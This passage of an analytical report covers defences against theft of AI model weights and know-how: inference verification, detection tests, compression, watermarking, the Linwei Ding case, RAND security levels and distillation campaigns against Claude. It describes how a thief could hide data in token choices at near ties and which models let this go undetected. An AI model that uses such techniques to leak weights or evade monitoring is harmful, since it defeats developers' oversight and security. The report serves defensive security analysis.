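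Rinberg and colleagues measured how much of the channel remained usable on four open-weight models, using 500 questions that users had asked chatbots and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, less than 0.5 per cent remained usable, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long.

The factor of 200 probably overstates what verification adds in practice. It compares verification with no protection, where a thief could send any token at any position and the text could be gibberish. A thief who wants the text to look normal has far fewer tokens to choose from. If such a thief can use a tenth of the channel's capacity, as Brown and colleagues assume, verification slows the theft about 20-fold.

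The paper also leaves unclear how often the check raises a false suspicion. Its abstract gives a rate below 1 in 100, but its body gives 1 in 10,000. If the rate is per token, a 500-token answer would contain up to five false suspicions on average at the abstract's rate, while only about one such answer in 20 would contain any at the body's rate.

The scheme works only if the thief, who may control the servers that run the model, does not control the trusted server or the records. Every outgoing answer must match an incoming question, and the thief must not be able to predict which answers the company will check. The thief must also be unable to choose the seeds. Otherwise, the thief could keep trying seeds until one produced the right words, and every token would pass the check.

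Even if all this holds, gaps remain. Data can leave by other routes, such as tiny delays between answers. Many providers speed up their models by letting a smaller model guess the next tokens, and some ways of doing so would force the check to accept more tokens. Rinberg and colleagues add that a thief might find questions that produce unusually many near ties. Their 500 questions came from ordinary users, so the ceiling could be higher for questions a thief picks.

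### Adding up weak evidence

One suspicious token proves very little, and Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how many should set off an alarm. Eleven months later, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposed a rule for deciding this. In its tests on four models, between 41 and 87 per cent of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so a company that investigated every mismatch would have to investigate a large share of its honest answers.

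Rounding mostly causes mismatches when two tokens are nearly tied, so a mismatch where one token was clearly ahead is harder to explain innocently. The company first runs the check on traffic it trusts. For each of seven distances, it measures how often an honest answer contains a mismatch at least that far from a tie. It then keeps a running score for each distance, which starts at 1, and updates it after every answer. The alarm goes off when the average of the seven scores reaches 200.

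Suppose 10 per cent of honest answers contain a mismatch at one of these distances. At its strongest setting, the test multiplies the score by 5.5 for an answer with such a mismatch and by 0.5 for an answer without one. For an honest server, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If every answer contains such a mismatch, the score passes 900 after four answers.

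The score behaves like a gambler's money at a fair table. A gambler who starts with one dollar and can't borrow has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of ever reaching 200 dollars. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5 per cent for errors in the initial measurements, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the company watches. The company has to measure again when it changes its software or when its customers start asking different kinds of questions.

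They tested the method against two attackers. The weaker one doesn't know the seed, so it can't tell which token an honest server would write, and some of its mismatches are far from a tie. The stronger one knows the seed and hides data only at near ties. The table shows how many answers the test needed to catch the weaker attacker and how often it caught the stronger one within 250 answers.

| Model | Weaker attacker: median answers before the alarm | Stronger attacker at the lowest rate tested | Stronger attacker at the highest rate tested |
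|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% caught at 0.0069 bits per token | 100% caught at 0.0357 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% caught at 0.0096 | 1.7% caught at 0.0464 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 5.6% caught at 0.0103 | 100% caught at 0.0474 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% caught at 0.0068 | 0% caught at 0.0304 |

The test detected the weaker attacker every time and never flagged honest traffic. The percentages come from 1,000 sequences per setting, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues made those sequences by resampling the same 250 answers, so the percentages are less reliable than they would be from 1,000 separate trials.

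For comparison, they also applied the classification by Rinberg and colleagues, which labels a token dangerous if it fails the seed check and was not among the model's most likely choices. They set the alarm to go off at the first dangerous token. This rule never detected the weaker attacker, who picks only likely tokens, and it raised an alarm on almost every honest sequence. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed using their labels that way, so the result mainly shows how much the choice of alarm rule matters.

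The more worrying result in the table is that the stronger attacker went almost entirely unnoticed on two of the four models. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and their honest mismatches were three to four times as common as those of the other two. More honest mismatches make a thief harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that the design is the cause, but it is common among large models, so somebody should test more of them soon.

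A company can try to limit the attacker by drawing the random numbers on a separate machine and hiding them from the servers that run the model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do not assume that the numbers would stay secret if an attacker completely took over the server. Both of their test attacks also relied on the customer receiving the model's probabilities along with the text, and Anthropic's interface, for one, does not provide those probabilities. Withholding the probabilities would stop these versions of the attack but not slower ones that need only the text.

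Slow leaks are much more dangerous for small secrets than for weights. At 0.0304 bits per token, a rate the test never caught on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 8,400 tokens, or 17 long answers. Rinberg and colleagues mention that a thief could copy an encrypted backup of the weights by some other route and then need only the key. Inference verification would offer little protection against that, so the key should never be on a server that generates answers.

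Anthropic, whose employee Keri Warr co-wrote both papers, has taken up the idea. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company set a goal in April 2026 to build a prototype by the end of September. In October it reported that the prototype was running on real customer traffic and checking that answers came from a particular set of weights. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which uncovered one extremely rare and harmless fault.

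The stated purpose of Anthropic's check was to detect secret changes to a model, not theft, although replaying the answers can help with both. Anthropic does not appear to have said how much hidden data could still get past the check. It also announced that it would soon move some inference into isolated environments. Five months earlier, it had said it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

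### How far the file can shrink

All these defences delay a thief in proportion to the size of the file, so a thief would want to shrink it first. Companies already compress models up to about fourfold, with little loss, to make them cheaper to run. Brown and colleagues point out that a thief can compress them further. A company needs the compressed model to run fast, but a thief can accept a file that takes a lot of computing to restore before it can be used.

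They claim that weights can be compressed at least 16-fold with little loss, and perhaps 100-fold. Their best-supported result is somewhat lower, at nearly 14-fold. They reduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, and its score on a broad multiple-choice exam, where guessing would give 25 per cent, fell from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent.

A model with 7 billion parameters lost more, with its score falling from 70.5 to 61.2 per cent at about sevenfold compression and to 48.5 per cent at almost elevenfold. Brown and colleagues used only a twentieth as much training to restore it, so a thief who trained it for longer might do better. They also found signs that larger models are easier to compress, but these come from comparing the numbers in the files before and after compression. They did not fully test what the largest models could still do.

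Shrinking a leading model's weights by a factor of 16 is therefore plausible but unproven. That factor also assumes the weights start at 16 bits each. If the company already stores them at 8 bits, a thief can shrink them only by a further factor of eight.

### How long a theft would take

Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a 1-terabyte model at a company that sends out 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day. (They print "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but their result of about one day only fits gigabytes.) Without protection, an attacker could extract the weights in a day. Verification leaves at most 0.5 per cent of the channel usable, so extraction would take at least 200 days.

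If the thief first shrinks the file 16-fold, the 200 days become 12.5. Neither paper makes this combined calculation, and nobody has tested such a theft from end to end. The table adds an invented 1 per cent chance per day that the company notices the thief in some other way. The chance of escaping notice is then 0.99 raised to the number of days.

| | Time needed | Chance that the thief escapes notice |
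|---|---|---|
| No verification, full-size file | 1 day | 99% |
| Verification, full-size file | 200 days | 13% |
| Verification, file shrunk 16-fold | 12.5 days | 88% |

Shrinking the file undoes most of the benefit. To bring the thief's chance of escaping back down to 13 per cent, the company would have to raise its daily chance of noticing the thief from 1 to about 15 per cent, or cut its outgoing traffic to a sixteenth. If the file shrinks only eightfold, the theft takes 25 days and the thief has a 78 per cent chance of escaping.

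The least realistic assumption here is that the chance of detection is the same every day. A thief who sends more data probably runs a greater risk each day, and Brown and colleagues admit that their model, which uses the same formula with a chance of 0.1 per cent, leaves this out. Shrinking the file on the company's servers would also take computing power that somebody might notice is missing.

The 200 days are a minimum, and a real thief might take longer. A full channel carries about 16 bits per token, and the stronger attacker gets 0.0304, or about 0.2 per cent of that. At that rate, stealing the full-size file would take about 525 days and stealing the shrunken one about 33.

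A stolen file also becomes less useful over time. If the AI Security Institute is right that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, a thief who needed 200 days to get the file out could end up with a model that hacks about as well as one anyone could download by then, while a thief who needed 12.5 days would have several months' head start. Verification can therefore make a theft pointless by slowing it down, but against a shrunken file it would have to be combined with a much tighter egress limit.

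### Marking each copy

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of altering a model's weights to protect them. Training a model so that its weights were harder to shrink made a difference of only 3 to 10 per cent. Another method regularly rearranged the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. They found that a capable thief could undo much of this rearrangement, although rebuilding a whole model was considerably harder than rebuilding one layer.

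They recommend the third, a forensic watermark. The company makes very small changes to some of the weights, in a pattern that only it knows how to find. The pattern encodes a short message unique to each copy, such as the data centre where it was running and the time the company marked it. The model works as before. Marking one layer took a tenth of a second on a single AI chip.

If a stolen file turns up, the company can read the message in its watermark and learn which copy the thief took and roughly when. Investigators can then concentrate on one building and a short period, and the company can fix the weakness the thief used. The watermark does not identify the thief. In court, the company would also have to show that it had not invented the pattern after the theft, which it could do by leaving a sealed description with a third party beforehand.

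The message survived a short round of further training without errors, but Brown and colleagues did not test whether someone could remove it on purpose. A thief who shrank the file only to get it out faster might also erase the watermark by accident. Shrinking discards much of the fine detail that holds the watermark, and restoring the smaller of the two models that Brown and colleagues shrank took more than 800 times as much training as the watermark test.

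The company also has to get hold of the file, since the model's answers alone do not reveal the watermark's message. It could get the file if a rival company published the stolen model as its own, but probably not if a military unit kept the model on its own servers. A rival that had only distilled the model would have no watermark in its file.

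## The Google engineer and the protection of know-how

An egress limit delays the theft of model weights because the files are enormous, but it does little to protect know-how, which takes up very little space. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied about 14,000 pages of internal company documents in 2022 and 2023. At 500 words a page, the text alone would come to about 42 megabytes. Ding's pages could be transferred in about 12 seconds under the same daily cap that would delay the 2.8-terabyte weight file for more than nine days.

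In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August and upheld the rest.

### How Ding copied the documents

Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States as a student in 2010 and joined Google in May 2019. He worked on software to make GPUs, the type of AI chip Nvidia sells, more efficient at machine learning, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). Google also designs its own chip, the TPU.

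The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* describes documents that explained the design of Google's TPU and GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer for training and running large models. The description does not mention model weights. Ding had taken part of the knowledge needed to build the supercomputer, but none of the models trained on it.

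Ding copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. He made the first upload on 21 May 2022 and the last on 2 May 2023, according to the dates from the indictment in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The government counted 1,255 documents in all. The Justice Department says just over 2,000 pages contained trade secrets, so most of the 14,000 pages probably played no part in the charges.

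The method probably also explains why nobody noticed for so long. As an employee, Ding did not have to break into anything. A PDF made from pasted notes does not carry the original's file name or any confidentiality label, and traffic from a Google laptop to a Google service is unlikely to look strange.

Meanwhile, he became involved with two Chinese companies without telling Google. Around June 2022 he began discussing becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young company. Prosecutors claimed, according to Courthouse News, that he was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 meeting investors for Rongshu, and that he held 20 per cent of its stock. In 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to develop systems for training large models.

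He was much less discreet in China. According to The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026), he pitched his product on stage in Beijing in November 2023 at an event run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm. A Zhisuan document from that month cited experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said an intern used his Google badge several times while he was away promoting the company, so that he would seem to be at the office.

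In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. Google detected the copying and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. But by the time he left, about 19 months had passed since the first upload and more than seven since the last.

### What the trial established about the Chinese state

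Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. Economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires the government to prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign state. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported.

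There was some evidence of a link to the state, but it was weak. In late 2023 Ding applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors argued that he meant to help two state-controlled organisations with an AI supercomputer and custom chips. An internal memo described his company's efforts to sell to public universities and city governments. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that selling to such bodies was enough for the espionage charges to go ahead.

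After the trial, Judge Chhabria decided that the dates did not support a conviction for economic espionage. The thefts ended in the spring of 2023, but the evidence of Ding's interest in state customers came from that autumn. In his order of 20 August 2026, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's Chinese colleagues had government ties, or that Ding had intended to give secrets to anyone in the government. The evidence suggested only that Ding had later "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

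Prosecutors tried to close the gap by citing the December 2023 download, which they called part of one continuing crime. Chhabria replied that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

The acquittal concerns only what the government proved about Ding's state of mind during the roughly 11 months of copying, not whether his plans would have helped the Chinese state if they had worked. In an earlier order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

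The case also shows that espionage law is poorly suited to an engineer who steals first and looks for customers later. A state that rewards people for bringing expertise home can benefit from thefts it never ordered. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) add in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that even a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of intent. Prosecutors may therefore find espionage hardest to prove when nobody ordered the theft.

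It is also unclear whether the documents were useful to China. Nothing reported from the trial shows that Zhisuan built the promised supercomputer, and Ding's lawyers told the court that the company was defunct.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay Google about $190,000. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, the probation office for no more than six and the defence for three months of home confinement, according to *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, from the Vietnamese outlet Soha. A sentence of that length may not deter an engineer who expects to get rich, although Ding has also lost his career and could be deported.

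The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions, and Ding has appealed his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets, which is easier to show than an intent to benefit Beijing. MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements came from its own research and had nothing to do with stolen secrets, the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*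 (2026) reported.

### Why know-how is hard to hold

Ding's theft of 14,000 pages was large for a theft of know-how. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is simple enough that experts at a RAND workshop thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. A clever trick may be more valuable than a complicated training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, even though the system is harder to steal.

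A company also has to share an insight with many people before it can use it. Suppose each of them has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of passing it on. The chance of at least one leak within a year is then 39 per cent if 500 people know the insight, and 5 per cent if only 50 do. This is an argument for compartments, which give each employee only the information needed for the job and also limit what a rival learns from any one leak.

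A company has few remedies after a leak. It can close an account and a court can seize a laptop, but neither can erase what an engineer remembers. The main limit on the damage is that know-how loses value over time. Some of Ding's documents were more than four years old when he was sentenced, and the machines they described may have been out of date. RAND notes that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon someone else has the same idea or a better one.

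Know-how can also leak by accident. RAND's experts worried most about human sources, and these include honest employees who say too much in a conference talk or over dinner. An internal coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may also reveal a confidential method to an employee who has no permission to see it. Ding left signs that an alert employer could have noticed, such as undisclosed jobs and a borrowed badge, but an accidental leak may leave none because it comes from someone with nothing to hide.

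Some insights become visible as soon as a company sells a product that uses them. For example, competitors could see that models did better when they reasoned at length before answering, and could then work on the idea themselves. A subtle change to the training process is not visible in this way, so it is easier to keep secret.

### RAND's five levels for know-how

RAND's report on insights defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, one for each of its grades of attacker. Each level includes the measures for protecting model weights at the corresponding level and adds measures for protecting know-how. The levels draw on the judgments of 20 specialists in AI and security, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025.

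| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it requires for know-how | Burden on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Basic security practice | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets (OC2) | Good industry practice and the first compartments | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Formal classification of information, a programme to detect insider threats, divided networks, checks on suppliers | Noticeable, but probably manageable for an ordinary company |
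| ISL4 and ISL5 | Leading states, in standard (OC4) and top-priority (OC5) operations | Progressively stricter compartments, isolated and shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, limits on researchers' travel and communication | Likely to change how the whole company works |

RAND lists 44 methods of attack, including six new ones that target know-how. These six include looking over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, and exploiting what former employees remember.

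The experts rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, including attacks through exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees, and tampering with shared software. These attacks mostly succeed because the company has been careless, so a company that skips ISL1 and spends its money on shielded rooms has the wrong priorities.

RAND acknowledges that its list of attacks is incomplete, that the measures within each level aren't ranked by priority, and that a company may not be able to reach ISL4 or ISL5 without government help. Technical controls can't stop people from talking, and some know-how will always be stored on individual laptops and phones.

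The scores behind the levels come from the experts' yes-or-no answers on whether an attack was feasible, which RAND combined and converted to a scale from 1 to 5. A high score therefore means that most of the experts thought an attack could work, not that it usually succeeds.

### Would these measures have caught Ding?

ISL3 is the first level designed to stop insiders. A company at ISL2 might still have limited the damage, because Ding worked on GPU software but also took documents about TPUs and network cards. If his job did not require those documents, ordinary compartments would have kept him out of them even if no one suspected him. But people who get thousands of chips to work together may need to read about all the parts.

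Classifying documents would have helped only if the company's software enforced the labels at the moment of copying, because the text lost its label once Ding pasted it into his notes. A rule that blocked pasting from the most sensitive documents, or that recorded unusually heavy copying, could have stopped him in the first weeks. It would also have inconvenienced engineers who copy text into emails for ordinary work.

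A programme to detect insider threats had more evidence to act on than any other safeguard. Ding spent about five months in China while holding an outside job, and later publicly presented himself as the head of an AI company. Someone used his badge to open doors while he was on another continent. Each of these signs could have an innocent explanation, but together they would have justified checking his uploads. Vetting him when he was hired would probably have found nothing, because the thefts began three years later.

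Under ISL3, the company would therefore probably have caught Ding long before December 2023, though perhaps too late to protect some of the secrets. If he had copied at a steady rate and the company had caught him after three months, he would already have taken about a quarter of the material.

A more careful insider could have avoided most of these traps. Ding copied documents almost wholesale and left a record of it. Someone who memorised the most useful ideas, resigned and joined a foreign company six months later would have left no uploads to find. RAND's security level for insiders works well against copying like Ding's, but much less well against someone who memorises ideas.

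### What stolen know-how is worth

Better methods halved the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to a measure RAND cites. That is nearly a threefold gain each year, so a rival with 50,000 chips that acquired a full year of better methods could do roughly what 150,000 chips could do with the old ones. RAND does not estimate how many months of progress a particular stolen insight would give a rival.

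This figure is an upper limit for most thefts because it covers progress across the whole field, and researchers published much of that. One company's unpublished methods would account for only part of a year's gain, and the thief would have to obtain most of them. The figure does not apply directly to Ding, who mainly took knowledge about hardware and the software that runs it.

RAND gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as one example of an insight. People compare a model's answers, and further training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. A rival who had stolen the technique before it was published could have used it to make every later model more useful, though the theft would not have included a finished model.

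Know-how is most useful to a rival that has enough chips and engineers to apply it but none to spare. RAND cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that better methods can make up for weaker hardware, because its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests after using about a tenth of the compute. The savings are easy to exaggerate, since DeepSeek's famous figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3. Outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A small start-up with few chips, such as Zhisuan, would have gained much less from the same documents.

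### What secrecy costs

Tight compartments can slow research, because researchers make progress by talking to each other. An engineer who can't see a neighbouring team's work may repeat its mistakes or work on a problem it has already solved. Restrictions on travel and conversation could also cause leaks, by pushing good people to take what they know to a company with fewer rules.

RAND accepts much of this. It expects security to conflict with productivity more when a company protects insights than when it protects weights, because the company can restrict access to a file of weights without changing how most employees work.

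Compartments are worthwhile if they save more of a company's lead than it loses through slower research. To take invented figures, suppose a theft would give a rival six months of progress, and strict compartments would cut the chance of such a theft over two years from 50 to 20 per cent. On average, they would save 1.8 months of the company's lead. Over the same period, the company would lose 4.8 months if compartments slowed its research by 20 per cent, but only 1.2 months if they slowed it by 5 per cent, so they would be worthwhile only in the second case.

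The calculation covers only the lead, but some insights could also help people with little expertise build dangerous weapons, and a company might reasonably accept a large delay to keep those secret. For ordinary improvements, the example favours ISL3 over anything stricter, unless the company has good reason to think a leading state has made it a priority.

The usual reply to the objection is that a company can be selective. RAND's levels allow a company to hold its weights at SL4 and its know-how at ISL2, or to apply strict rules to only a few insights. That would spare most researchers most of the inconvenience. But RAND also warns that protecting only the most valuable insights may not be enough. Choosing them is also difficult, because the importance of a new idea is often unclear until many people have tried it and therefore know it.

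## Copying models by questioning them, 2024–2026

A company can let only a few employees see its model's weights and its methods, but it has to show customers the model's answers because it sells them. In distillation, a rival collects those answers and trains its own model on them, which it can do without hacking the company or recruiting an insider.

Distillation is a legal and common technique that developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. The dispute is about distilling somebody else's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from training competing models on their output, and Anthropic doesn't sell to China. A Chinese company that distils Anthropic's model, Claude, therefore has to break the terms of service and usually has to pretend to be someone else.

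### From questions to a trained copy

The teacher is the model that gives the answers, and the student is the model that learns from them.

1. Choose the questions. The developer picks a skill, such as fixing software, and writes or collects thousands of tasks that call for it.
2. Collect the answers. A program sends the questions to the teacher and stores the replies, along with the teacher's reasoning if that is visible.
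3. Filter. The developer discards wrong, repetitive or badly written answers. A computer can check code by running it, and another model can score essays.
4. Train. Software adjusts the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

Suppose a stored answer contains "the patient has a fever", and the student gave "fever" a probability of 5 per cent after "the patient has a". Training might raise that to 40 per cent, and it also raises the probability of every other word in the stored answers. Visible reasoning is valuable because it gives the student more words to learn from. If the teacher replies to a maths problem with only "42", the student learns almost nothing, but a worked solution of 2,000 words shows it every step.

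Chinese researchers have described the procedure openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In one November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

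A teacher model can also grade the student's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. The student attempts a task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that get high grades, so the student can learn solutions that the teacher never wrote.

### What passes to the copy

DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1 model into four smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family is a good public example. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and on GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam. Model size here means the number of parameters a model uses for each token.

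| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model reaches 95 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only about 70 per cent on the other two tests. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on GPQA, so the smallest student model's result there reflects little scientific knowledge. The Qwen models could also do much of the mathematics before they were trained on R1's outputs, so distillation accounts for only part of any score.

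A student model mostly learns the skills covered by the questions put to the teacher model, while a thief who copies the teacher's weights also gets its other abilities. The student's developer doesn't get the teacher's architecture or training methods, so it still has to work out for itself how to build the next model.

Anthropic warns that the student model is also unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This depends mostly on the student's developer, who can remove all of the teacher's refusals from the training data or keep them all. The developer can evidently also add the restrictions it cares about. Anthropic saw DeepSeek use Claude to write harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

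### What Anthropic says it found

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Epoch AI thinks that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, about 7,700 per exchange, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. If DeepSeek's exchanges were equally long, it collected a little over 1 billion. So DeepSeek, the best known of the three, collected by far the least, and Claude's answers probably explain little of its progress up to then. It may have taken much more from other companies' models. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the output of American models and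 get around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

In its next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers. The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026) gives the figure for Alibaba, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) adds those for three others. The daily averages are calculated as if each campaign lasted the whole period.

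| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | June to July | 3.4 million | 56,000 |

At its July rate, DeepSeek would have passed its February total in just over four hours. In a June letter to American lawmakers, Anthropic had already attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba. That period overlaps with the one for the other Alibaba figure, so the two figures can't be added together.

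Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude instead of answering them with their own models, and used Claude's answers as training data. Moonshot allegedly showed customers those answers under the name of its Kimi model. This gives the developer realistic questions for free. Some of the conversations contained sensitive information.

Anthropic based its February accusations on internet addresses, payment methods, account data and information from other companies, and traced some accounts to named DeepSeek researchers. Outsiders can't check these records, and Anthropic could benefit from the accusations because it competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter chip controls. But OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, reported a similar campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* and linked a core part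 of it to people associated with Moonshot.

### The American government's advisory

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of large-scale distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies' advisory, calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and not just a supplement to it. The agencies also think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

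Some of the agencies' details can't be right. They list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at most three of the 12 were on sale before R1 appeared. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. Both came out after the period the agencies give, and too late to have helped train the original V3 or R1.

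The agencies may have combined several campaigns into one. DeepSeek published updated versions of V3 throughout 2025, and the December version could have drawn on every model on the list. If so, the advisory gives the wrong period and wrongly implies that these models explain R1, the release that alarmed Washington.

The list for Moonshot has oddities too. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download. The agencies also claim that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. Anthropic had switched Fable off worldwide for most of June, which left Moonshot little time to use it, though perhaps enough for the last stages of training. Anthropic's report mentions only one distillation case involving a model of Fable's class. According to Infobae, Zhipu tried Fable and gave up. If Zhipu's attempt was that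 one case, the agencies' claim about Moonshot must be based on evidence from outside Anthropic's report.

They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But that data may have cost little. Even at ten times the inference cost that RAND cited, 4 billion tokens would cost $200,000. The larger omission is what American companies spent to build models that could produce such data.

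This makes the advisory an unreliable source on which American model helped which Chinese one. It doesn't mean that the campaigns didn't happen, since Anthropic and OpenAI describe them from their own records.

### The replies

Moonshot denied in July that K3 was produced by distillation. It attributed the improvements to changes in the model's architecture, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. The denial came before Anthropic's September report and OpenAI's statement. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the September accusations.

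Beijing does not appear to have replied to the advisory. The Straits Times reported that when American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Chinese policy documents encourage factories to use distilled models because they are cheap, but do not tell anyone to distil American models. An institute at Fudan University (2026) sees the accusations as a pretext for new technology controls.

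Critics also call the American companies hypocrites. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The charge of hypocrisy is fair and weakens Anthropic's claim to sympathy, but it is irrelevant to whether the Chinese companies distilled Claude or how much they gained from it.

### Finding the accounts

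Anthropic looks for accounts that act together, for example by paying with the same card or sending thousands of variations of one question. The three agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits.

Distillers respond by spreading their requests over more accounts. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, its roughly 3,500 accounts each averaged about one exchange every 100 seconds around the clock. Moonshot allegedly forwarded about 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, which is less than many ordinary customers send.

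Detection errors also harm honest users. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000 would flag 9,000 distillers and almost 10,000 honest customers. The company can investigate before it closes an account, but that takes staff and gives the distillers more time.

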